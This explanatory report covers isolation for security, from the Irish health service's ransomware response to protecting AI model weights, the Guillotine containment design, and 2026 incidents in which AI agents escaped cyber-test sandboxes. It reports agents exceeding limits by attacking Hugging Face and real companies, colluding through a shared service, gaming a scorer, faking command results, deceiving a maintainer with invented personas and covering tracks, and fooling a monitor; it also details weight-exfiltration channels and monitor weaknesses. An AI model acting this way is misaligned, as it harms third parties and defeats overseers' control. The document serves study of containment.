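Drills would help, but they have to last long enough. Some Irish clinicians had rehearsed the switch to paper and managed it well at first. PwC found that the procedures covered the loss of a single system for a limited time, not the loss of all systems for weeks. The utilities that CI Fortify asks to plan for months of isolation could also make the mistake of preparing only for short, limited outages.

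PwC wrote that the services best able to keep going were arguably those that relied on paper records. It took this as a sign that the health service needed a lot of modernization, with better protection built in, while Geer would presumably take it as a reason to keep the paper. Both have a point, since the paper-based clinics were harder to disrupt but could not share a patient's records with a hospital across the country. The sensible course is to digitize the records and keep practicing with paper, but that practice is easy to cut from a budget because it produces nothing on an ordinary day.

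### Gmail, WhatsApp and personal phones

When the HSE went offline, its staff opened Gmail accounts, sent messages over WhatsApp and used their own phones. Some hospitals and community services bought their own internet domains and equipment. The HSE had no approved alternative ready, so within two weeks it gave staff special permission to use personal email for work.

Using private accounts kept patients safer in the short term, because a test result sent over WhatsApp is better than no result. But the HSE had disconnected its network to protect patient data from intruders, and staff were now putting some of that data into accounts the HSE could not monitor. Anyone who stole an employee's email password could have read the patient data in that account without access to the health network.

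The HSE withdrew its permission on August 12 and told staff to delete the data from their own devices. Some hospitals and community services told PwC that they had received no clear instructions on how to do so. Staff also had to find clinical information in personal accounts and paper notes and enter it into the restored systems, where duplicates and errors were likely.

PwC advised the HSE to set up a separate messaging and file-sharing service, with accounts for all staff, before the next emergency. The service would be one more connection to defend against attackers. But staff under pressure will find some way to communicate, and the HSE can at least monitor a service it has chosen.

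## Isolating AI models: two purposes and the designs proposed for each

The Irish health service disconnected its network to keep intruders away from its computers. Developers of AI models isolate their systems for the same reason, but they may also want to stop the model from reaching anything outside, which requires different barriers.

One aim is to stop thieves from copying a model. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which is almost the whole expense. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) put the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

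The other aim is to keep a running model from acting on the outside world. Many models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. To observe an agent without letting it affect real systems, developers run it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment.

Isolation that protects a model's weights from theft may not restrict what the model does, and vice versa. A model whose weights are kept behind guards and locked doors may still be answering millions of customers. A sandbox without internet access stops an agent from sending email, but an employee could still walk out with the weights. The two risks also involve different amounts of data, since a thief has to move a huge file, while a harmful command may take only a few words.

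### RAND's five levels of protection for weights

Much of the vocabulary for protecting weights comes from the RAND report. For it, Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including staff from AI companies and national security agencies, about the security of frontier models (the most capable at a given time). They listed 38 ways to steal weights and set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

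| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | How it isolates the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Ordinary access controls only |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers; guests use a separate network, which may be only a VLAN |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use a restricted program, a connection with limited output, or a room with no network |
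| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Weights sit in a physically separate setup with a few managed connections |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, or in a sealed device that cannot release them |

At SL3, researchers who need to examine the weights freely can do so in full isolation, in a room whose computers have no outside connection and where nobody may bring in or remove a storage device. RAND considers this promising but expensive and hard to extend to many people. SL4 requires separation. At SL5, nobody works alone with the system, and staff may not connect an outside device to it even to repair a serious failure.

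An AI company that sells access to its model must keep some copies online. For those copies, RAND proposed a sealed device that would answer questions but could not output the weights, similar to the hardware that banks use to guard encryption keys. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed widely about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels therefore organize expert judgment, and nobody has measured which attackers each one stops. The Defense Science Board had the same difficulty when it compared isolated bombers with ordinary ones.

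### What the highest level would require

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from a nonprofit task force whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

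The design places one isolated network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, and most research happens there. It contains "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building, which hold the model weights and run only software that staff have tested and signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave on a restricted machine. The rooms have no wireless devices or cameras, and at least two cleared people must be present.

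The outer network is "air-gapped" from other networks, but it can span several cities over encrypted lines, so it may still rely on outside cables. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each line, because a flaw in one is unlikely to exist in the other. They list as an open question whether long-distance lines can withstand an attack by a state.

The enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to one another, so people have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives. This could prevent developers from training one model across several distant data centers, or at least force them to find new methods. One idea, which the draft calls speculative, is for each site to train separately and exchange updates once a day on hand-carried drives.

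Training also needs a lot of outside data, some of which may contain text written to corrupt the model. The draft requires staff to hold incoming data in a separate area until automated tools have screened it, with people reviewing anything suspicious. The draft acknowledges that no known screening method reliably catches sophisticated attempts. Natanz had a similar weakness, since the isolated plant still needed files from outside.

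The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Buildings and chips take years to prepare, so companies would have to start long before that decision. Makers of current AI chips generally do not promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. Private background checks may also be too weak to find a spy, so companies may need the government's help.

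*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, goes further, arguing that only governments can provide the secure sites and counterintelligence that SL5 requires. It also argues that companies have little reason to pay for added layers of security, because each layer costs much more than the one before and most of the benefit goes to society. Utilities have a similar reason to delay preparing for isolation. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort, partly because AI will give less wealthy attackers abilities they now lack.

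The two aims overlap when a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider. An enclave that stops a thief from sending out the weights should also stop the model. But the enclave would not stop the model from planting a flaw in research code it writes for its owners, and the first draft contains no measures specifically for that danger.

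### Limits on outgoing data

The large size of model weights helps defenders. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2024), proposes using this by limiting how much data can leave a data center. If the only cable out can carry 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controls every computer inside still cannot send out more than that. The limit has to be in the hardware, or the intruder could raise it.

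A company cannot set the limit below what its customers need. Roy Rinberg estimated in *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) that OpenAI produces about one terabyte (TB) of text a day, and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. An intruder who took over the whole connection could therefore steal the model in about a day.

Compressing the text allows a lower limit. The minimum time to steal a model is:

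days = W / (D × c)

Here W is the size of the weights, D is the amount of text customers need each day, and c is the compressed size of that text as a fraction of the original. With W and D both at 1 TB:

- Without compression, c is 1, and the theft takes 1 day.
- If c is 0.10, it takes 10 days. Rinberg and colleagues reached this on chatbot conversations without losing a word.
- If c is 0.03, it takes about 33 days. They reached this on mathematics and programming answers by having the model shorten them first.

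The compression works because a small language model can predict much of the text. If both ends of the cable have the same small model, the sender transmits only enough to correct the model's predictions. Weights are much less predictable, so a thief cannot compress them nearly as well.

These times are for a thief who uses the whole connection, which would block the customers' answers and alert the company. A thief who used 1 percent of it to avoid notice would need 100 days without compression and 1,000 days with a tenfold reduction. The limit mainly gives the company time to discover the theft. Rinberg's estimates are rough. A reader who checked them put both the model's size and the daily text from one data center at 1 to 10 TB, so the minimum time without compression could be anywhere from 2.4 hours to 10 days.

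RAND's limits are much stricter. One SL3 option lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits the output to 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. That is 3.5 GB a year, so copying 1 TB would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the file's size, because thieves may manage with a rougher copy or only some of the weights. Copying a tenth of the file would still take more than 28 years.

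SL4 limits each protected setup's total yearly output to a small share of the size of the weights, for example 5 percent. For a 1 TB model, that is about 137 megabytes (MB) a day. A company sending customers 1 TB of text a day would need about 7,300 separate setups, each with its own copy of the weights to guard. Even if the text were compressed tenfold, the company would need 730. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought companies could use them without much inconvenience, while others expected severe harm to legitimate use. Both could be right, since a limit that suits a research laboratory may be impossible for a public service.

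Anthropic has adopted upload limits, according to Rinberg and four co-authors, including Keri Warr of Anthropic. A thief who controls the company's servers might still hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a check that estimates how likely the genuine model was to produce each piece of text. Unlikely choices may carry hidden data, so the check puts an upper bound on how much a thief can smuggle out this way. It does not help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its normal behavior, because the genuine model did produce those answers.

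### Why short messages get through

An output limit protects a file only if the file is large compared with the permitted traffic. A limit of 400 KB an hour, or about 111 bytes a second, lets a 32-byte encryption key out in less than a third of a second.

Small additions to a model are also vulnerable to theft. Some organizations take a public model and train a private add-on of perhaps 10 to 200 MB that adapts it to their work. Rinberg estimated that a team of about 20 people sends out 0.7 GB a day in normal use. If outgoing data were limited to that amount, the add-on could be copied out in 20 minutes to seven hours, depending on its size.

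RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods developers use to improve models, some of which are small enough for a person to pass on in a brief conversation or learn by glancing at a screen. To protect these methods, a company has to restrict who knows them, which also makes it harder for its researchers to work together.

Limiting how much a model can output does little to stop it from acting, because a command to open a circuit breaker takes only a few bytes. A limit that blocked the command would have to be close to zero, and the model could then do almost nothing useful.

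### An AI that only answers questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) analyzes an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy discussed how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They defined containment as keeping the AGI from tampering with its surroundings without permission and keeping what testers observe accurate, since testers who see false results may release a dangerous system. They thought the strict measures others had proposed were too burdensome for competing companies, and argued that lighter ones could still reduce the risk. They wanted researchers to develop these lighter measures early, so that they would not have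 to work perfectly on the first try.

*Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) describes containment as controlling what passes between an AGI and humans. This is broader than a box that restricts only the computer, because it also covers the people who use it. The central difficulty with containment is that a model is useful only if people consult it, and it then affects the world through what they do with its answers.

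If an isolated model writes control software for a power company, and an engineer carries that software across the air gap and installs it, the model's work then operates the breakers even though nobody has broken a rule. Unlike the contractor who may have unknowingly carried hostile code into Natanz, the engineer knows about the code but may not understand all of it.

The philosopher David Chalmers put the difficulty briefly in a remark that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes, calling a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". The paper concludes that powerful AI systems are uncontainable. It also cites a mathematical proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, which in outline runs as follows:

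1. Assume that a checker exists that can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any harmless program P and build a new program that runs P and then, if P ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if P finishes, so the checker could tell us whether P ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer that question for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

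The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that works for every possible program. A developer needs to judge one particular system and can refuse to run anything it cannot judge. An air gap also works without predicting what a program will do. Chalmers's remark is the stronger objection because it applies even to a perfect barrier. But it concerns a system that lets nothing out, and developers can choose how much to let out.

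One way to limit the information that leaves an isolated model is to allow only short answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 different messages (2¹⁰). In the study behind Rinberg's post, a weaker model, Haiku, attempted a problem, asked a stronger one, Opus, ten yes-or-no questions and then revised its answer. This closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. On the easier tests, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered the questions itself, so much of the improvement came from thinking them up.

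Rinberg and colleagues designed the exchange to save bandwidth. In a comment on the post, another researcher suggested using it with a strong but distrusted model, because yes-or-no answers would give the model little chance to plant a hidden flaw in a program. This seems plausible, but the experiment measured accuracy, not resistance to sabotage. A single answer can also do harm, for example if someone asks whether a radar signal is an incoming missile.

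### Guillotine and its physical cut-offs

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) proposed what they believe is the first detailed computer design for confining a dangerous AI. The design guards against attacks by the model itself once it has been trained and is in use. It starts from a hypervisor, a program that runs other programs in separate compartments and controls their access to the machine.

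An ordinary hypervisor shares processors and memory with the programs it supervises, and traces of its activity can leak to them. In Guillotine, the model and its supervisor would run on separate processor cores with separate memory, so the model could not observe or alter the supervisor. Everything the model sent to a network, disk or other device would pass through the supervisor, which could read, change or block it. The supervisor could also pause the model and inspect its memory.

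Administrators could restrict the model in steps. They could limit what it receives and sends, or block all its communication but leave it running for study. If that was not enough, they could cut the power and disconnect the cables, either reversibly or by damaging them so that they would need replacing. As a last resort, they could destroy the whole installation, for example by flooding it. These cut-offs guard against the model getting past the controls in its software and chips.

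Seven administrators would share control. Loosening the restrictions would take five votes, but tightening them would take only three. A model would have to persuade or deceive five administrators to gain more freedom or to prevent a shutdown, because any three could order one. But three mistaken or disloyal administrators could also take a working service offline. A broken cable could do the same, because the system would shut down if the supervisor and the administrators' console lost contact.

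Most companies would not adopt Guillotine voluntarily, since it makes a model more expensive to run. Mickens and colleagues want laws to require it for models that pose a risk to society as a whole, and want inspectors to visit the sites to check the hardware and the cut-offs. A company that complied could receive some protection from lawsuits. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, found the research interesting because many proposed AI safety policies lack strong technical means of enforcement.

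The hardest part of the design is deciding when the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues leave this to a separate detector, which they treat as a black box, although they sketch several ways to build one. The supervisor can show the detector every word the model writes, but recognizing bad advice may require as much knowledge as giving good advice. A cut-off also comes too late for any answer that somebody has already acted on. A hospital or power company that relied on the model would lose it at shutdown, much as a utility loses its remote AI services when it isolates itself.

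The Guillotine paper acknowledged that its argument was speculative, because the AI systems it feared did not yet exist. Models got out of several test environments in 2026, which has made the danger less hypothetical. But Guillotine exists only as a design, so nobody has measured how well it would contain a model or how much it would slow one down.

### Offline models for military and other sensitive work

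Some organizations isolate a model to protect themselves from its supplier. *Securing Intelligence*, a report from the US defense research center MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for national defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026).

Advocates of isolating AI models to protect users' data worry mainly that a company running a model in the cloud can see everything its customers ask. They cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. For an intelligence agency, even the questions may be secret, since they show what its analysts are looking for. Laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation are another reason not to send information to a supplier abroad. If the agency runs the model on its own isolated network, its questions and documents stay there.

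Isolation also limits the damage from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in text it will read. An analyst could still carry a document with hidden instructions across the air gap, and the model might follow them. It could then mislead the analyst, but it could not send secrets to an outside computer.

Running a frontier model offline at a customer's site can make its weights harder to protect. A military base, for example, needs its own copy of the model, which gives thieves another place to attack. RAND counts such installations among the settings where companies have to guard their weights. The developer also cannot see how the customer uses the copy, and someone has to deliver every update by hand.

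Viggh and Tsagaratos also warn that hidden biases in a cloud model could influence reports or executives' decisions. An air gap partly addresses this problem, because the supplier can no longer change the model without the customer's knowledge. But any bias already in the weights has the same effect offline. If the model's summaries consistently understate one kind of threat, officers who read them may do the same.

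This kind of isolation protects the user's data but does not limit the model's influence on its users, who may trust it more because it runs on a secure network. To guard against that influence, users need a source that does not share the model's errors, such as an analyst who reads the original documents. The US military applies the same principle when it checks a missile warning with both radar and infrared satellites.

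## Test environments that failed to contain AI models in 2026

In 2026, models made by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked or tried to attack real organizations during three sets of tests. OpenAI ran one set, Anthropic ran another, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models, ran the third.

All three measured how well a model can break into computers. For such tests, evaluators usually switch off the filters that stop a released model from helping with an attack, to find out what the model could do without them. The test environment is then the main protection for everyone outside it.

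The environments failed in different ways. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier the company had built. Anthropic thought its environment had a barrier, but it had none. AISI deliberately connected its models to the internet and restricted them only with a rule about what they should attack.

| | OpenAI (barrier broken) | Anthropic (barrier absent) | AISI (only a rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended limit | No direct route to the internet or to other agents | No internet connection | Attacks on a simulated network only |
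| Gap | Flaws in a shared service that was itself online | A connection left open by mistake | Open internet access, with no instructions on its use |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, from old records | AISI |
| Time until noticed | 12 days (July 8 to 20) | About seven months for the earliest case | Three days (July 25 to 28) |

### A service that every sandbox shared

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each agent worked in its own sandbox. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal service called Artifactory, which downloaded packages from the internet for them. OpenAI explains in its technical report that this was meant to reduce direct contact with the outside. But it also linked every sandbox to the same internet-connected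 machine.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) then conducted an outside investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the Redwood Research scientist who proposed upload limits for data centers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they point out that Artifactory is not designed to stop its users from communicating. An agent could see what other agents were fetching and leave notes where they would find them.

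OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on July 7. On the evening of July 8, an agent that was stuck on its task left a request for help. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 were no more than about 6 percent of them. But an agent that found a way out could share it with the rest, so the barrier had to withstand even the most successful agent.

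The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory that its maker did not know about. They found passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and by July 11 they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In total, they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

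The agents did not need to do any of this, even to cheat. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym research paper that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their account fits the evidence better, since OpenAI acknowledges that most of the agents already had their flags.

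More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it, often after noting that it was outside their task. One agent that did not take part called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and added, "We won't." The attack faded partly by accident, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

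### Two months of warning signs

The attack came after two months of similar behavior, some of which OpenAI's staff had seen:

- On May 12, during training, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file.
- By May 26, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.
- On June 26, agents took administrator control of Artifactory.
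- On June 27, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On July 4, the agents' traffic made Artifactory crash. Staff discovered the break-in the next day and took the service offline.
- On July 7, testing resumed with a rebuilt copy. Agents were back on the internet by July 8.

The repair in early July erased the agents' messages and closed the flaw they had used, but every sandbox could still reach a shared service that was connected to the internet. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the message board was, although other staff had seen it in May and June. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary it published the same day that they "should have".

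Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert went off at OpenAI because agents were misusing Artifactory's credentials in its research systems, where they gained full control of a group of computers. Staff linked this activity to Hugging Face on July 20, when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI then delayed its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

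OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is for the version in use in late August, so it may benefit from hindsight. But the agents discussed their plans so openly that even a weaker monitor would probably have caught some of them.

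### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they marked in the text.

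OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, which covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, the later break-in at OpenAI, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators could not question the internal research model that powered about 95 percent of the agents involved. The public therefore has independent evidence of how the agents worked together, but only OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May and of what training contributed to the agents' behavior.

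The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had them analyzed by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent or so of the agents in the incident. The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7 percent of the records, an agent had faked the result of a command, although every case the investigators found was a small trial.

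The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages to check their coverage, and concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The count of about 1,200 agents is therefore probably close. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on the AI analysts' summaries. They also say they worried that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

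### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six runs, all in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online without either company knowing.

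- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into its fictional target, found a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that instead. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, expecting its fictional target to install it. This was a supply-chain attack, and 15 real systems installed the package within about an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages in sandboxes. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.
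- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognizing that the company was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models needed only basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and did not have to bypass a barrier to get online.

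The first review missed a fourth case because an automated search had overlooked a set of runs that were also online. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its connection to its target, which made its task impossible. It tried to quit eight times during the run, but the command did not work. It also looked for other ways to reach the target, got into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it had used up its computing allowance.

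Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious. This is reassuring, but the reviewer was another Claude model, and the first search had also relied on AI. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to records from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

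Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In most runs the model probably never looked for another target, so this rate does not measure how often a model misbehaves when it can get out.

Similar configuration mistakes by one supplier, Irregular, exposed the tests of two developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also gone online from a test in Irregular's environment. One of them had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target.

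### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). It reasoned that the models had treated real systems as part of an exercise because Anthropic had misinformed them. In September it revised this view. It now thinks the models were reckless and engaged in what it calls biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also says it should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

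During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified the information it saw as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its steps. When fresh copies of the model saw each piece of the same information by itself, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. Mythos 5 could evidently recognize the signs, but it seldom did so once it was pursuing its plan.

In a second, more troubling experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the site was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the site might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. A mistaken belief therefore seems not to have been the whole problem, since correcting it should have changed the behavior.

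What Mythos 5 believed about the site still affected its behavior to some extent. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the site was on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated site to use instead. Reminders about the limits of the task also worked, but their effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90 percent of the time immediately after reading a reminder, and 40 percent of the time after taking three more steps.

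The other models had different faults. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission, and it interacted with the company's site in about 69 percent of replays. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was only reading. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, its newest at the time, had stopped without prompting. But when the company replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

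Anthropic found no single cause in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, and it released the other, partly because employees found it more useful. Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

The revised explanation is better supported than the original, at least for Mythos 5. It does not excuse the people who set up the tests, since Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to conceal what they did.

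### Instructions as the only limit

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. The testers also intended limits on how the agents used the internet, but did not tell the agents what those limits were.

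AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, in which agents went beyond what AISI had intended. The most serious was an attempt by Mythos 5 to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which none of the models in Anthropic's own incidents had done. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

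AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert when it detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI knew its machines were online and was monitoring what they sent, but at Anthropic nobody expected any internet traffic, and the January case went unnoticed until August. Companies that wrongly believed their control systems were air-gapped made the same mistake as Anthropic.

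AISI does not consider this an escape. It had also confined the agents to virtual machines, and none of the agents tried to break out. The virtual machines protected AISI's own systems but not people on the internet.

One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. In a similar incident, outside researchers found about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI confirmed the incident. In both cases, as with Artifactory, the agents communicated through a place where all of them could write. Keeping agents apart therefore requires both separate sandboxes and finding every place outside them that more than one agent can change.

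### Tasks that nobody could finish

Many of the agents that misbehaved had tasks they could not complete, or thought they could not. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. If they are right, models must have cheated on some of the tasks they passed.

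Two of Anthropic's four incidents began when the target disappeared. Opus 4.7 looked elsewhere only after failing for a long time to get into its own target. Mythos 5 is an exception because it reached the internet after about 30 of its nearly 1,900 steps. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions made the agents think no permitted solution existed.

This suggests letting the model stop as a precaution. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit every time within four steps of losing its target. This option takes almost no effort to add, though some models might use it to avoid work that is merely hard. It would not prevent all rule-breaking, since some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had all they needed to solve the task properly.

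### Better barriers or better-behaved models

One response to these incidents is that the models needed stronger isolation. AISI argues that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Evaluators can check whether a machine is online before a test, but nobody can yet reliably predict how a model will behave. Anthropic's pre-release tests for misconduct did not reveal a problem this serious. All three organizations have since tightened internet access during tests. Commenting on AISI's report, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, wrote that AISI itself had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026), which places responsibility on the people who ran the test.

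Others see the models' conduct as the root problem, and OpenAI's incident is their best evidence. The company had tested its sandbox, but the agents still found unknown flaws. Any useful environment needs some way to bring in software or data, as Natanz did, and a persistent model will examine that route for weaknesses. Conduct also differs between models in the same environment. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). The runs were not fully independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind, but the gap is large.

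The two explanations can be combined in a rough formula:

incidents = runs × chance that a way out exists × chance that the model misuses it

Suppose a company makes 100,000 runs, one environment in 1,000 has an open connection, and the model misuses an open connection 30 percent of the time. With these invented figures, the company can expect 30 incidents. Closing nine out of ten open connections would reduce this to three, as would cutting the rate of misuse to 3 percent.

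The formula treats the two probabilities as independent. They were roughly independent in Anthropic's incidents, where the connection was open whatever the models did. In OpenAI's incidents they were linked, because the agents were searching for gaps and worse conduct therefore made finding a way out more likely.

Poor containment during training can also teach models to work around their environments. OpenAI trained its internal research model during the weeks when agents could already use Artifactory to exchange messages and reach the internet. The company found that agents had earned rewards in training for working around their environments, and that they tried to do so more often as training went on. The leaky barrier in training therefore probably helped produce the behavior that later broke the barrier in testing. Anthropic found related evidence in a simple simulation of the Hugging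 Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks carried it out in 38 percent of runs.

A model's bad conduct can also weaken the other safeguards. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it relied on the model's claim that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the model's reasoning was removed.

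Newer models seem to behave better, but the evidence is hard to interpret. When Anthropic simulated its incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly concluding that the environment was fake. Evaluators may never be able to measure directly whether a model would harm real people, because a realistic test would have to put real people at risk.

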